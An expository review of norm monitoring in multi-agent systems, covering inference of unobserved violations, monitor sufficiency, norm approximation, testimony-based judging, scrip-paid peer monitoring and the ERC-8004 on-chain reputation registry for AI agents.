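In Criado and Such's running example, robots r1, r2 and r3 serve six offices, a to f, connected by corridors. A norm forbids a robot from entering an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

A state is the set of changeable facts that hold at one moment, which here means the robots' positions. The map of the corridors never changes, so the monitor stores it separately. An action has four parts:

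⟨name, pre, con, post⟩.

The precondition, pre, lists what must be true before an agent can perform the action, and post lists what the action changes. For example, to move from a to b, a robot must be in a, and a corridor must lead from a to b. Afterwards the robot is in b and no longer in a. The part called con covers actions that depend on what other agents do at the same time, such as lifting a crate that needs two robots. Each agent performs one action per step.

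The monitor knows where every robot starts. After that it has only a partial state, a list of the facts it is sure of. Each action it observes adds to this list, because the precondition must have held just before the action and the effects must hold just after. The robots make these moves:

| Step | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a to b, on camera | d to a, unseen | e to a, unseen |
| 2 | b to c, on camera | a to e, unseen | a to b, on camera |

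In step 1, r2 and r3 both break the norm, because r1 is in office a when the step begins. A monitor that checks only the moves on camera detects no violation in this step, because the only move it saw took r1 into an empty office. Criado and Such discuss violations only in step 1, but r3's second move also breaks the norm as they write it, because r1 is still in b when step 2 begins.

### Only one explanation

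Criado and Such's first algorithm, full reconstruction, works through step 1 as follows:

1. The monitor collects what it knows about the states before and after the step. Before it, r1 was in a, r2 in d and r3 in e. After it, r1 was in b, and r3 must have been in a, because a camera filmed r3 leaving a in step 2.
2. It lists what each unseen robot could have done. Corridors lead from d to a and e, and from e to a, d and f.
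3. It combines these moves in every possible way and discards the combinations that contradict the known facts. Since r3 ended up in a, it cannot have gone to d or f. Two combinations remain. In both, r3 moved to a, while r2 moved to a in one and to e in the other.
4. It keeps only the actions that all the remaining combinations share. If these combinations are S₁ to Sₖ, the result is R = S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ, which here contains just r3's move from e to a.
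5. It adds these actions to the observed ones, updates both states and checks the norms.

The monitor can now record a violation by r3 that no camera filmed. The verdict is also fair, because r3 could have gone to f, which was empty.

### Two explanations, one of them innocent

Suppose instead that r3 had started in f, leaving office e empty. The monitor knows that r2 was in d but doesn't see where it went. r2 may have moved into a, where r1 was, or into e. Only the move into a breaks the norm. Neither move appears in every combination, so the monitor adds neither to its record, and its verdict is "unknown".

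If a camera films r2 leaving a in the next step, r2 must have moved into a, and the monitor records the violation. But this evidence has to arrive immediately, because the algorithm reviews each step only once, when the next step's observations come in. If r2 stays off camera for longer and then appears somewhere it could have reached in time only through a, the algorithm would not go back and infer the violation, though a person could.

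The same reasoning could clear an agent in the file-sharing network. Suppose B's controller, which monitors only one of B's two connections, has not detected query 17 leaving B, but an agent C then answers the query. If B is C's only neighbour, B must have relayed it. If C has another neighbour that also had the query, C may have received it from that neighbour, so whether B relayed it remains unknown. The controllers would have to share their observations to make these inferences.

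### A cheaper search

The number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten unseen robots with four exits each could have moved in about a million ways (4¹⁰), and twenty robots in about a trillion. Criado and Such give the worst-case cost of full reconstruction as

O(|Ag|^(|D| × I)),

where |Ag| is the number of agents, |D| the number of kinds of action, and I the largest number of ways to fill in the details of one kind, such as which robot moves and between which offices.

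Approximate reconstruction considers each unseen agent separately:

1. For each agent, the monitor lists the actions that fit the known facts before and after the step.
2. If an agent has only one possible action, the monitor concludes that the agent performed it and adds its preconditions and effects to the known facts.
3. The new facts may rule out actions by other agents, so the monitor repeats the first two steps until it learns nothing new.
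4. For each agent that still has several possible actions, the monitor checks whether the norms forbid all of them. If so, the agent must have broken a norm, even though the monitor cannot tell how.

Twenty robots with four exits each require 80 checks per round instead of a trillion combinations. The worst-case complexity is O(|Ag|² × |D| × I).

Criado and Such call a violation "identified" if the monitor knows which action the agent performed, and "discovered" if it knows only that all the possible actions were forbidden. In the original example, r2 could have moved only to a or e. Both were occupied, so the monitor discovers a violation by r2. Their full reconstruction does not check whether all the possible actions were forbidden, although a designer could easily add this.

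The approximate search can miss inferences that depend on how agents' actions constrain each other. Suppose lifting a crate takes two robots, and the monitor did not see what X and Y did. Y must have been lifting, while X was either lifting or moving into an occupied office. The full search finds that X must have helped Y, which rules out a violation by X. The approximate search leaves both possibilities open because it does not check X's actions against Y's.

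### How many more violations this finds

Criado and Such tested both algorithms on simulated buildings with randomly placed corridors and cameras. Large buildings had 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots. The full search was too slow for most of these buildings, so they also simulated small ones with 3 to 10 offices and 2 to 5 robots. Every robot chose its moves at random for 100 steps, and each experiment ran 100 times. The baseline was a monitor that used only the actions it observed. The table gives the share of violations detected, counting both identified and discovered violations.

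| Corridors with cameras | Large: baseline | Large: approximate | Small: baseline | Small: full | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 16% | 32% | 38% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 32% | 68% | 72% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 56% | 88% | 91% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% | 76% | 99% | 99% |

The approximate search does slightly better than the full search in small buildings only because it also counts discovered violations. Criado and Such report that in large buildings it improves on the baseline by an average of 39% in relative terms. The largest gain in the table for large buildings is 26 percentage points, at 60% coverage.

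The approximate search helps more in buildings with fewer corridors. In large buildings with only as many corridors as offices, it raised detection from 51% to 98%. With a corridor between every pair of offices, it raised detection only from 42% to 56%. When a robot can go directly between any two offices, there is nearly always an innocent explanation for what the monitor saw, so inference works best on agents with few options.

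A second set of experiments used randomly generated actions, norms and roles, with up to 500 agents. The approximate search again detected more violations than the baseline. For example, when the monitor observed 40% of actions, the approximate search detected 68% of violations and the baseline detected 35%. In small scenarios, also with 40% of actions observed, the full search detected 56%, the approximate search 45% and the baseline 32%. These scenarios included actions that depended on each other, which give the full search its advantage.

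Surprisingly, the approximate search detected 44% of violations in the large scenarios even when the observation probability was zero. The monitor could still see when an agent did nothing, which in this simulation happened only when the agent had no other action available. It also knew each agent's roles, and a role allowed at most about a tenth of all actions. Criado and Such explain in the journal version that some real monitors can similarly tell which computers have sent data without being able to read it. An access provider watching encrypted file-sharing traffic would be an example.

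Criado and Such report worst-case complexity but no running times. They say that the approximate search handled up to 500 agents, 128 actions and 128 norms. They don't report false accusations, but there should have been none, because the monitor's list of possible actions matched the simulated world exactly. The agents acted at random, whereas an agent that knew where the cameras were could choose violations that had an innocent explanation, such as entering an occupied office only when the office next to it was empty. This would lower the detection rate.

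### Violations that no inference can detect

However good the inference, observations may not contain enough information to determine whether a norm was violated. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when this happens. They call a complete course of events a run and treat a norm as the set of runs that comply with it. A monitor is a function m that maps each run r to m(r), the set of runs that the monitor considers possible when r takes place.

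The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) breaks the norm, and compliance if every run in m(r) keeps it. If some runs break it and others keep it, the result is "indifference", which corresponds to Criado and Such's "unknown". A monitor is sound for a norm if it reports only real violations, complete if it reports all of them, and sufficient if it is both.

A monitor that never rules out what actually happened is sound, because the true run is always among those it considers. Completeness is harder to achieve. Bulling and colleagues prove their main theorem for norms and monitors written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Informally, a monitor is sufficient exactly when it can distinguish every violating run from every compliant one.

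The paper's example is a narrow stretch of road with a car waiting at each end. The car from the right has priority, and the two must not be on the stretch together. One possible monitor checks only whether the left car gets through before the right one, so it detects a left car that pushes ahead and finishes first. If the cars enter together and leave together, they break the norm, but the monitor cannot distinguish this from some compliant runs.

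Adding monitors can solve the problem. Two monitors together consider possible only the runs that neither has ruled out:

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(r) = m₁(r) ∩ m₂(r).

Bulling and colleagues find three simple monitors for the road that together detect every violation, though none is sufficient alone. In the robot example with office e empty, a single camera between d and a would be enough to judge whether r2 violated the norm. If the camera films r2, then r2 went to a. If it doesn't, r2 did not go to a and so did not violate the norm, regardless of its other actions.

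A designer could use this analysis to check whether the planned monitors are sufficient before installing them. The check is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponential time on difficult cases. The necessary monitors may also exceed the budget. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, gives the example of a smart home where nobody may turn the thermostat up or down, or open the window while the air conditioner is on. A sensor for the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the budget is 5. The window sensor alone would record every opened window but not whether the air conditioner was on. The more expensive sensor covers both thermostat norms, but the owner then cannot afford the window sensor.

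### Changing the norm to fit the monitor

If adding sensors is too expensive, an operator can replace the norm with a weaker one that the existing monitor can check. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to find the best replacement. The paper models a monitor as a set of yes-or-no tests on a state, so the monitor cannot distinguish two states that give the same results.

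In the paper's example, cars may not exceed 60 mph on one section of a ring road, and the only possible speeds are 60, 70 and 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor therefore cannot distinguish 70 from 60 to check the limit, but it can check a weaker norm that bans driving at 80. This norm misses drivers at 70, but anyone who breaks it has also broken the original limit.

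A norm n′ approximates a norm n if the monitor can always check n′ and every violation of n′ is also a violation of n. It is optimal if no other approximation catches a violation that n′ misses. Alechina and colleagues write a norm as (c, O(φ), d) or (c, P(φ), d), where c is the condition that activates it, φ is what it requires or forbids, and d is the deadline. The optimal approximations are

(c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻),

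(c, P(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

A minus sign marks a stricter version that the monitor can check and that holds only where the original certainly holds. A plus sign marks a looser version, which holds wherever the original might. The approximation therefore resolves every doubt in the agent's favour. Suppose the deadline is 12.30 and the monitor's clock shows only the hour. The monitor treats an agent with a duty to fulfil as late only from 13.00, when the clock first shows that the deadline has passed. It treats a ban that lasts until 12.30 as over from 12.00, because while the clock shows 12 the ban may already have ended.

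Finding the optimal approximation can take exponential time, and Alechina and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no method can avoid this in general.

Criado and Such object that an operator cannot always change the norms, since an online marketplace, for instance, cannot rewrite trading law to suit its monitor. This is a good objection to replacing the law, but a marketplace could keep the law and use the approximation only to decide when to lower a reputation score. Other agents would then need to know which norm the score reflects. A clean record on the ring road, for example, would mean only that the driver had never been caught above 70. Alechina and colleagues want agents to know which norms are really in force so that they can decide rationally whether to comply, which on this road would presumably lead a rational driver in a hurry to drive at 70.

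### Using the verdicts in a reputation score

Criado and Such's rules for reaching a verdict cause a problem for reputation. If any agent is out of sight, the monitor can establish that a prohibition was broken, but it cannot record the prohibition as fulfilled, because an unseen agent might have broken it. A robot filmed entering an empty office therefore gets no credit for complying. For obligations, the monitor can establish fulfilment but not violation when an agent is out of sight, so an agent that repeatedly fails to meet its obligations may have no violations recorded.

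Suppose an agent breaks a prohibition on 10 of 100 occasions, and the monitor catches five violations and returns "unknown" for everything else. A beta score based only on the five definite verdicts is 1/7, or about 0.14, although the agent complied 90% of the time. Ignoring the unknown verdicts distorts the score because they are not a random sample of the agent's conduct. An observer who knows the total number of occasions and the detection rate of 0.5 can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to recover the true violation rate, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The monitor should therefore also report the number of unknown verdicts.

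### How an innocent agent could still be convicted

Criado and Such require reconstruction to be sound, meaning it must never report a violation that did not happen. The monitor adds an action to its record only if no other explanation is possible, and applies a norm only if it is certain the norm's condition held. When it discovers a violation without knowing which action the agent performed, Criado and Such suggest that a system based on the presumption of innocence should assume the least serious one. The record may then name an action that never happened, so anyone who relays the verdict should say that the action is a guess.

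Even when a discovered violation is correct, it can be unfair to hold it against the agent. In the original example, both exits from d led to occupied offices, and the example leaves out the option of standing still, so r2 had no lawful move. Its violation is no evidence that it tends to break norms. Criado and Such say in a footnote that their purpose is to monitor norms, not to determine responsibility. They note that a case like this may be due to a badly designed norm, or to an agent that manoeuvred itself into a position where it could only break the rules. But they also suggest that discovered violations could be used to ban offenders or to watch them more closely. It would be reasonable to watch r2 more closely, but not to ban it.

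The monitor is guaranteed to be sound only if its list of possible actions is correct. If robots can stand still but the list omits this, r2 may have stayed in d and done nothing wrong. If the map omits a corridor from d to c, r2 may have moved to c without breaking the norm, because c was empty. In both cases the monitor would report with certainty that r2 broke the norm. The operator can tell that something is wrong when no action on the list fits the observations, but has no such warning when the list is faulty and an action on it still fits.

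Such mistakes are likely in an open system. A building's owner can survey the corridors, but the agents come from different makers, and one may have an ability that nobody has listed. The list must also include the effects of each action, and Criado assumes that an action always has the same effects.

Criado also assumes that observations may be incomplete but are never wrong. Suppose r3 moved from e to f, which was empty, and in the next step a camera filmed r2 leaving a but identified it as r3. The monitor would infer that r3 had gone from e to a and record a violation against it. The false move would also enter the monitor's information about the robots' positions and could lead to further errors.

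The monitor could use the unknown cases, for instance by counting half a violation when an agent has one lawful and one forbidden explanation. In the file-sharing network, where a score falls once the recorded violation rate exceeds one third, this would eventually exclude an honest agent that was often out of sight. The monitor could instead ask r2 where it went, as Muller and Vercouter's agents do when they suspect a lie, but r2's maker would then have to write code for it to answer, and r2 could lie.

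## Testimony and paid monitoring by the agents themselves

Another robot may have seen robot r2 even if no camera did. Agents are often better placed than any sensor to observe one another, but they need a reason to look and to tell the truth. One of the two designs below relies on agents to complain about violations, and the other pays them to look for violations.

### A complaint about a shipment

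In *Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), Torres da Silva, Duran and colleagues propose that agents testify about violations that affect them. They want to enforce norms on actions that leave no message to intercept, such as altering a shared file. They also object to gateways because they regard intercepting messages as a breach of privacy. Their design still exposes some private messages, since a witness can report one it received, but only those that somebody complains about.

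The main example is a cargo consolidator, an agent that combines small shipments from several exporters into one load to reduce the cost. A norm forbids it to change its shipping schedule after presenting it. Suppose an importer, Importer 3, complains that the consolidator has done so. A judge agent then takes seven steps:

1. It checks who the witness is. The operator may deploy special enforcement agents whose word is enough to convict, but Importer 3 isn't one.
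2. It checks that the norm applies to the accused.
3. It asks the consolidator whether it is guilty. A confession would end the case and reduce the penalty, but the consolidator denies the charge.
4. It looks for evidence specific to the norm. The schedule on file matches the one that Importer 3 describes as the new one, but there is no log to show whether it was ever different.
5. It asks two other importers and two exporters for statements, called depositions. All four say that the consolidator is guilty.
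6. It combines all the statements, giving more weight to agents with better reputations.
7. It decides that the accused is probably guilty, that it is probably innocent, or that the case is undecided.

In step 4, the judge concludes that the witness lied if the schedule on file matches the original. A consolidator that changed the schedule could therefore restore the original before the judge looks, and the judge would acquit the consolidator and blame an honest witness.

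A second norm, on late delivery, has a similar problem. When an importer complains that its cargo hasn't arrived, the judge asks the exporter for the consolidator's receipt for the goods. If the exporter has none, the judge treats the complaint as false, even though the cargo may not have arrived.

### How much each statement counts

The judge combines the statements using subjective logic, Audun Jøsang's method for reasoning with uncertain opinions. An opinion consists of degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. If a witness with reputation R says "guilty", that statement gives the judge a belief in guilt of R and an uncertainty of 1 − R. The judge weighs a denial by the accused in the same way, as evidence of innocence.

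Torres da Silva and colleagues merge these opinions two at a time. For statements like these, their formulas reduce to a simpler rule. Each statement has the weight

w = R/(1 − R),

and if G is the total weight for guilt and I the total weight for innocence, the probability of guilt is

G/(G + I + 1).

| Agent | Statement | Reputation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importer 3, the accuser | Guilty | 0.74 | 2.8 |
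| Importer 1 | Guilty | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Importer 2 | Guilty | 0.97 | 32.3 |
| Exporter 1 | Guilty | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| Exporter 2 | Guilty | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| Consolidator | Innocent | 0.95 | 19.0 |

This gives a 67% probability of guilt, the same figure as in the paper. Most of it comes from Importer 2, whose statement counts almost eleven times as much as Importer 1's. Without Importer 2, the probability would fall to 31%, and the judge would presumably acquit the consolidator even though four agents still accused it.

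The consolidator's reputation also seems too high. The consolidator had broken the same norm five days earlier, so the paper's formulas give it a reputation of 0.90 instead of 0.95. This difference of 0.05 would reduce the weight of its denial to 9 and raise the probability of guilt by 13 percentage points, to about 80%.

The rule fails for agents with the maximum reputation, 1. Every agent starts with this reputation and loses some of it for each recorded offence, so an agent without a record has infinite weight. If such an agent denies a charge, no number of witnesses with reputations below 1 can convict it. If it accuses an agent that has a record, its word alone gives a 100% probability of guilt. When two agents without records contradict each other, the formulas divide by zero.

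Newcomers have no record either, so a competitor could register a new identity and use it to convict the consolidator. Capping reputations at 0.9, for example, would limit any single statement to a weight of 9, but a party could still register several identities.

### The price of giving evidence

A conviction lowers the offender's reputation by the norm's importance multiplied by the probability of guilt. The norm on schedules has an importance of 0.3, raised to 0.33 for a repeat offence, so the consolidator loses 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.22. This loss fades to zero over 15 days. If a confession counts as certain guilt, confessing would have helped the consolidator only if it reduced the penalty by more than a third.

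The reputation system averages this conduct score with a separate score for truthful testimony. The consolidator has never made a false accusation, so its truthfulness score is 1. After both offences, its conduct score is 0.58 and its overall reputation is 0.79. The judge uses overall reputation to weigh testimony, so missing a deadline makes an agent less credible as a witness. The truthfulness score alone would be a better guide to an agent's honesty.

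If the judge acquits the accused, the accuser's truthfulness score falls instead. This penalty is smaller than the one for the offence itself, because Torres da Silva and colleagues consider a violation usually more dangerous than a false accusation. They describe no penalty for false depositions in step 5, so a witness can apparently support a friend's lie without being punished.

An honest witness that the judge does not believe receives the same penalty as a liar. If Importer 3 had been the only witness against the consolidator, the probability of guilt would have been 12%. An importer that expects no support is therefore better off keeping quiet, unless the reward for a successful accusation is large.

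*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) considers only schemes that never penalise a truthful agent. In its example, students mark their own home exams, and the teacher can call a few of them into class to check their scores. The cargo judge cannot guarantee that it will never penalise a truthful agent, because it has no comparable way to find out what happened.

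### A circle of reputations

An agent's reputation determines how much its testimony counts, and the resulting verdicts change the reputations. This should help if the reputations are roughly right at the start, because agents caught lying have less influence in later cases, but if they are wrong, the errors can grow. Suppose Importer 3 alone makes an honest accusation against the consolidator, fails to convince the judge and loses 0.1 of its reputation. The weight of its statements falls from 2.8 to 1.8. The consolidator's earlier offence counts for less over time, and its reputation rises to 0.97. If Importer 3 then makes another honest complaint, the calculated probability of guilt is only 5%.

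Torres da Silva and colleagues say that the reputations in their system are not biased by other agents' opinions, because they come from verdicts instead of ratings. But in the cargo case, the verdict comes almost entirely from what other agents said. Since reputations and verdicts depend on each other, only evidence that doesn't rely on reputation, such as a signed receipt or the word of a reliable enforcement agent, can correct errors in them. A log of changes to the schedule would have settled the case in step 4 and required less of the agents than testimony does.

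Collusion makes the problem worse because the rule adds up the weights as though every witness had observed the event independently. Seven agents with reputations of 0.75 outweigh the consolidator's denial by 21 to 19, even if six of them are only repeating what the seventh told them. Torres da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to tell true testimony from false. They also note that violations without witnesses go unpunished, and suggest rewarding agents for testifying. Rewards would bring more complaints, but would also make false accusations more attractive when other agents are ready to confirm them.

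### Tokens for checking posts

In the 2016 paper on decentralised monitoring, Alechina and colleagues pay agents in scrip to check one another. Scrip is a virtual currency that agents earn by monitoring and spend on having their own actions carried out. The payments cannot come from fines, because an offender can escape a fine by changing its name.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that scrip had already been used to remedy free riding in file sharing. An agent pays a token of scrip for each file it receives and earns one for each file it provides. A free rider soon runs out of tokens, so the other agents don't need to know its reputation.

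The 2016 paper applies the idea to a website where agents post content and a norm bans, for example, copyrighted images. It assumes that a monitor that checks a post will find any violation and can prove it to others at almost no cost. Monitors therefore have good reasons to be honest, because a false accusation fails for lack of proof, and a monitor that hides a violation or only pretends to check loses the chance of a reward.

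In the simpler version of the model, violations are accidental. Each round, the system picks one of n agents at random to submit a post, and each agent submits one post per unit of time on average. A post is worth 1 to its agent if it appears, and a share b of posts break the norm. Checking a post lowers the monitor's payoff by α, which is between 0 and 1. Agents discount later gains by a factor δ, which is close to 1 for a patient agent.

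Suppose one post in five breaks the norm, so b is 0.2. A round then goes as follows:

1. The poster pays one token to a randomly chosen agent that is below a fixed maximum. An agent without a token cannot post.
2. All agents with fewer than k tokens volunteer to monitor, and the system chooses one of them at random.
3. If the monitor finds no violation, the post appears.
4. If it finds one, the system discards the post. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/b tokens, here five, pays that amount to the monitor.

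One check in five finds a violation, so a monitor earns on average one token per check, the same as the price of a post.

A random agent pays for somebody else's violation because payments between agents keep the total number of tokens constant. If a central organisation collected the fees and paid the rewards, chance could leave too many or too few tokens in circulation. Hardly anyone would need to monitor if there were too many, and many agents could not post if there were too few. Having the poster pay would also keep the total constant, but every poster would then need six tokens in hand instead of one.

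Alechina and colleagues add that random payment costs each agent the same on average as paying for its own violations, because violations are accidental and equally common for all agents. In an open system, some agents may violate norms more often than others, and the makers of careful agents would then subsidise the makers of careless ones.

### When monitoring is an equilibrium

In a threshold strategy, an agent volunteers only when it has fewer than k tokens. An agent with plenty of tokens has no need to work, but if it runs low it risks being unable to post. It should volunteer earlier when many other agents are volunteering, because it may wait a long time for its turn.

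Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, there is a threshold k such that, when all agents use it, none can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone. The agents together then check every post and find every violation. A threshold of zero is also an equilibrium, in which nobody monitors and everybody posts freely. The operator therefore has to announce the better equilibrium and rely on enough agents to follow it.

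In the second version, agents break the norm on purpose because a bad post is worth κ > 1 to them. Perfect enforcement is impossible in equilibrium, since if monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Monitors would then have nothing to find and would only pretend to check, so agents would again gain from submitting bad posts.

The remedy is for the system to check only some posts, chosen after the agents submit them. Suppose a good post earns 1 and a bad post earns κ if it goes unchecked. If the system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, a bad post goes unchecked with probability 1/κ and earns 1 on average, so agents have no preference between good and bad posts. For example, if κ is 2, the system checks half of all posts.

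Because monitors earn tokens only by finding violations, the system needs some violations to keep going. The designer chooses a tolerable rate β\*, such as 5%, and pays 1/β\* tokens for each violation found, here 20. If the observed rate β moves clearly away from the target, the system checks posts with probability

1 − β\*/(βκ).

With κ = 2, an observed rate of 10% raises the share of checked posts to 75%, which makes bad posts unprofitable. At the target rate, the system checks half the posts, so half the violations, or 2.5% of all posts, go undetected. The designer can make β\* as small as it likes, but the detection rate at the target rate remains 1 − 1/κ.

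Taken literally, the adjustment formula stops all checks if the observed rate falls to 2.5%. Nobody then finds violations, so the observed rate cannot rise and the checks never resume. This could happen if most agents refused to post anything bad, and the remaining offenders could then post bad content undetected. The equilibrium excludes this case because every agent in it posts bad content at exactly the target rate. A minimum checking rate would probably fix the problem.

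### Running the system without a centre

The agents can take over the organisation's remaining work. They keep their own copies of the membership list and of everyone's token balance, and update them when agents publicly announce payments. They choose a monitor with a leader-election algorithm, which gives each candidate the same chance of winning and no reason to cheat. They can also use the algorithm to decide whether to check a post. If κ is 4, the agents elect one of four candidates and skip the check only if the first candidate wins, so they check 75% of posts.

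If an agent doesn't post on its turn or doesn't pay when chosen, the others assume it has left and remove it from the list. To join, an agent posts a request at a public address. Newcomers start without tokens, like new clients of Minsky and Ungureanu's database, so an agent can't recover spent tokens by rejoining under a new name. If the average number of tokens per agent changes too much as agents join and leave, the agents multiply all balances by the same factor.

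Alechina and colleagues also consider groups that cheat together. They call a system m-resilient if no group of up to m agents can gain by deviating from the agreed strategies. A group might cheat by having one agent deliberately submit a bad post so that another can find it and collect the reward. The random choice of monitor makes this hard to arrange, and members of the group may themselves have to pay. Agents cannot gain by falsifying balances either, because they compare their records and the whole system stops if any two records differ.

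This protects against greed but not sabotage, since a single agent can stop the system by lying about a balance. Alechina and colleagues suggest Byzantine agreement, a family of methods for reaching a common record despite dishonest participants. These methods work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, or with any number if the agents can use cryptographic signatures. Alechina and colleagues have no formal proof that the rest of the system withstands malicious agents.

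### What the simulations test

The theorem applies to large systems but gives no minimum size. Alechina and colleagues therefore simulated the version with accidental violations, using b = 0.2, a threshold of five and an average of two tokens per agent. They compared the share of agents holding each number of tokens with the predicted share. With 1,000 agents, the distance between the simulated and predicted distributions stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it stayed below 0.05, which they consider possibly tolerable.

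They also started from an extreme distribution, in which every agent had either no tokens or nine. The system came close to the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

In another test, five agents paid one token each for a violation, instead of one agent paying five. The tokens settled into a noticeably different distribution, and more agents had none. But no agent suddenly lost five tokens, and the system settled slightly faster.

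These results support the claim that the theory works with as few as 1,000 agents, at least for the distribution of tokens. They don't test the incentives, because every simulated agent followed the threshold strategy whether or not doing so was in its interest.

The incentives may be weaker than they look, because every post gives a token to a random agent, including agents that never monitor. In the model's steady state, for a large system with the same settings, an agent that never volunteers would have enough tokens for about 60% of its posts, and one that follows the threshold strategy would have enough for about 69%. The extra posts are worth the work only if the effort of a check is less than about a tenth of the value of a post. The theorem guarantees that a suitable threshold exists for sufficiently patient agents, but it doesn't show that five is suitable.

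The free tokens also weaken the protection against false identities. A new name starts with no tokens, but it soon receives some from other agents' posts, and it gets its own turns to post. A party that registered ten names and did no monitoring would get ten times as many turns and free tokens as it would with one name.

### When monitors can disagree

Monitors cannot always prove a violation. For instance, whether a Wikipedia article is balanced is a matter of judgement. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) note that in such cases a monitor may report a violation because it dislikes the content, or ignore one because it agrees with the content. They replace the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee, which accepts a submission if more than half its members approve.

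The payments depend on whether members agree, which is called peer prediction. Members who report their honest judgement will usually agree, so agreement can replace a correct answer that nobody can look up. A member that disagrees with the majority pays the submitter one token. A member that votes with the majority to reject a submission receives a reward, which is about four tokens if a fifth of submissions are bad. A member that votes with the majority to approve it receives nothing.

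A member that rejects everything without looking gains four tokens a fifth of the time and loses one the rest of the time, so on average it roughly breaks even. An honest member earns up to about 0.8 tokens per check if mistakes are rare, minus the cost of checking.

However, this works only if the other members are honest too. Always approving is also an equilibrium, because no member gains by being the only one to object. Alechina and colleagues expect the honest equilibrium in practice because most members want the norm enforced. That seems reasonable for Wikipedia, but less so for agents that have no interest in the system's standards.

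Committees are also expensive. If each member errs 10% of the time, the paper's basic scheme needs ten members to keep the committee's error rate at or below 0.05%. Taking part is then rational only if a check costs less than a tenth of the value of a submission. The paper also outlines a cheaper two-stage scheme.

### Cost, collusion and the work left to peers

Testimony takes no work until somebody complains, but a complaint can then take a lot. The cargo case needed statements from six agents. With scrip, agents check every post, or a fixed share of them, even if nothing is wrong. Alechina and colleagues calculate that monitoring accidental violations is worthwhile if each violation harms the system by more than (b + α)/b times the value of a post, where b is the share of posts that are bad and α is the cost of checking one. If α is 0.1, the threshold is 1.5 times the value of a post when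 a fifth of posts are bad, and 11 times when one in a hundred is. Complaints are therefore likely to take less work than paid monitoring where violations are rare and the victims notice them.

Scrip resists collusion better than testimony does, mainly because it relies less on the monitor's word. In the 2016 design, a monitor has to produce proof, and the poster cannot choose who checks its post. In the testimony system, the accuser decides when to complain, and its friends can supply the evidence. Choosing witnesses at random would help there too, but usually only the agents affected by a changed schedule know about the change.

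Scrip also depends on checking an action before it takes effect. Agents submit posts and wait, so a monitor can stop a bad one, much as a gateway would. A consolidator doesn't ask permission to change its schedule, so a monitor can't stop the change beforehand. The testimony system can deal with this and many other actions, but only after the harm is done.

Neither design restricts how an agent reasons, but both give it monitoring work. Torres da Silva and colleagues require agents to know the norms that apply to them and to others whose violations would affect them, and to be able to testify. They say that an agent that cannot understand the norms should not take part. In the scrip system, an agent that wants to earn tokens must be able to recognise a bad post, and in the decentralised version it must also keep accounts and take part in elections. A developer who only wants an agent to ship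 goods or post prices must therefore also build part of a monitoring system.

The scrip system does not produce reputations, but agents could compute them from the violations that monitors find. For accidental violations, these would be accurate, because monitors check every post and prove every finding. When violations are deliberate, agents are indifferent between good and bad posts only if rejection is the only penalty for a bad post. If publishing reputations added another penalty, agents would post less bad content, and monitors would earn too little to keep checking.

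## ERC-8004: a public registry of feedback on AI agents

ERC-8004 also collects statements about agents, but it is a running system, and anyone can read the more than 150,000 statements it has gathered. It is a standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter it). The ledger can also hold programs, called smart contracts, which anyone can call for a small fee known as gas. ERC-8004 defines three such contracts, called registries, which an AI agent can use to look up another company's agent before doing business with it.

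De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. Its identity and reputation registries have been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, they now run on more than twenty networks.

### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token belongs to the agent's owner, who can transfer or sell it. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services, but the owner can leave this link empty.

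The Reputation Registry stores ratings. Any address on the blockchain can submit one, and reviewers don't have to register.

The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks. An agent would ask a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator would respond with a score from 0 to 100 and a link to its evidence. The validator might repeat the task after putting up a deposit that it loses if it reports falsely, or it might use hardware that can prove which program ran. This is the only one of the three registries designed to hold evidence from anyone other than a client, and it is not yet in official use. 0G Labs (2026) lists only the identity and reputation contracts in the deployment it added to the official code in June. In September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn the Validation Registry for rework. Some outside developers have connected their own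 validators, including one on a test network that contributors describe in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread.

### One entry, from client to score

Suppose a client agent pays a research agent 70 cents for a summary. It pays through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* leaves payments outside the standard, but a client can cite one in its feedback. The rating then takes this route:

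1. The client sends the Reputation Registry the research agent's number, the value 875 with one decimal place (so 87.5), and up to two tags, such as "quality". It can add a link to a file containing details such as a receipt.
2. The registry checks that the client is not the research agent's owner or authorised operator. It does not check whether the two have ever dealt with each other.
3. The registry stores the value and the tags and publishes the link. The client can later revoke the rating, which marks the entry but does not delete it, and anyone can append a reply.
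4. A second client chooses which reviewers to count, and perhaps a tag, and asks for a summary. The registry returns the mean of the matching ratings.

If three reviewers rate an agent 87.5, 90 and 60, the mean is about 79, but a client that counts only the first two ratings gets 88.75. The registry therefore holds no official score, and each client's result depends on whose ratings it selects.

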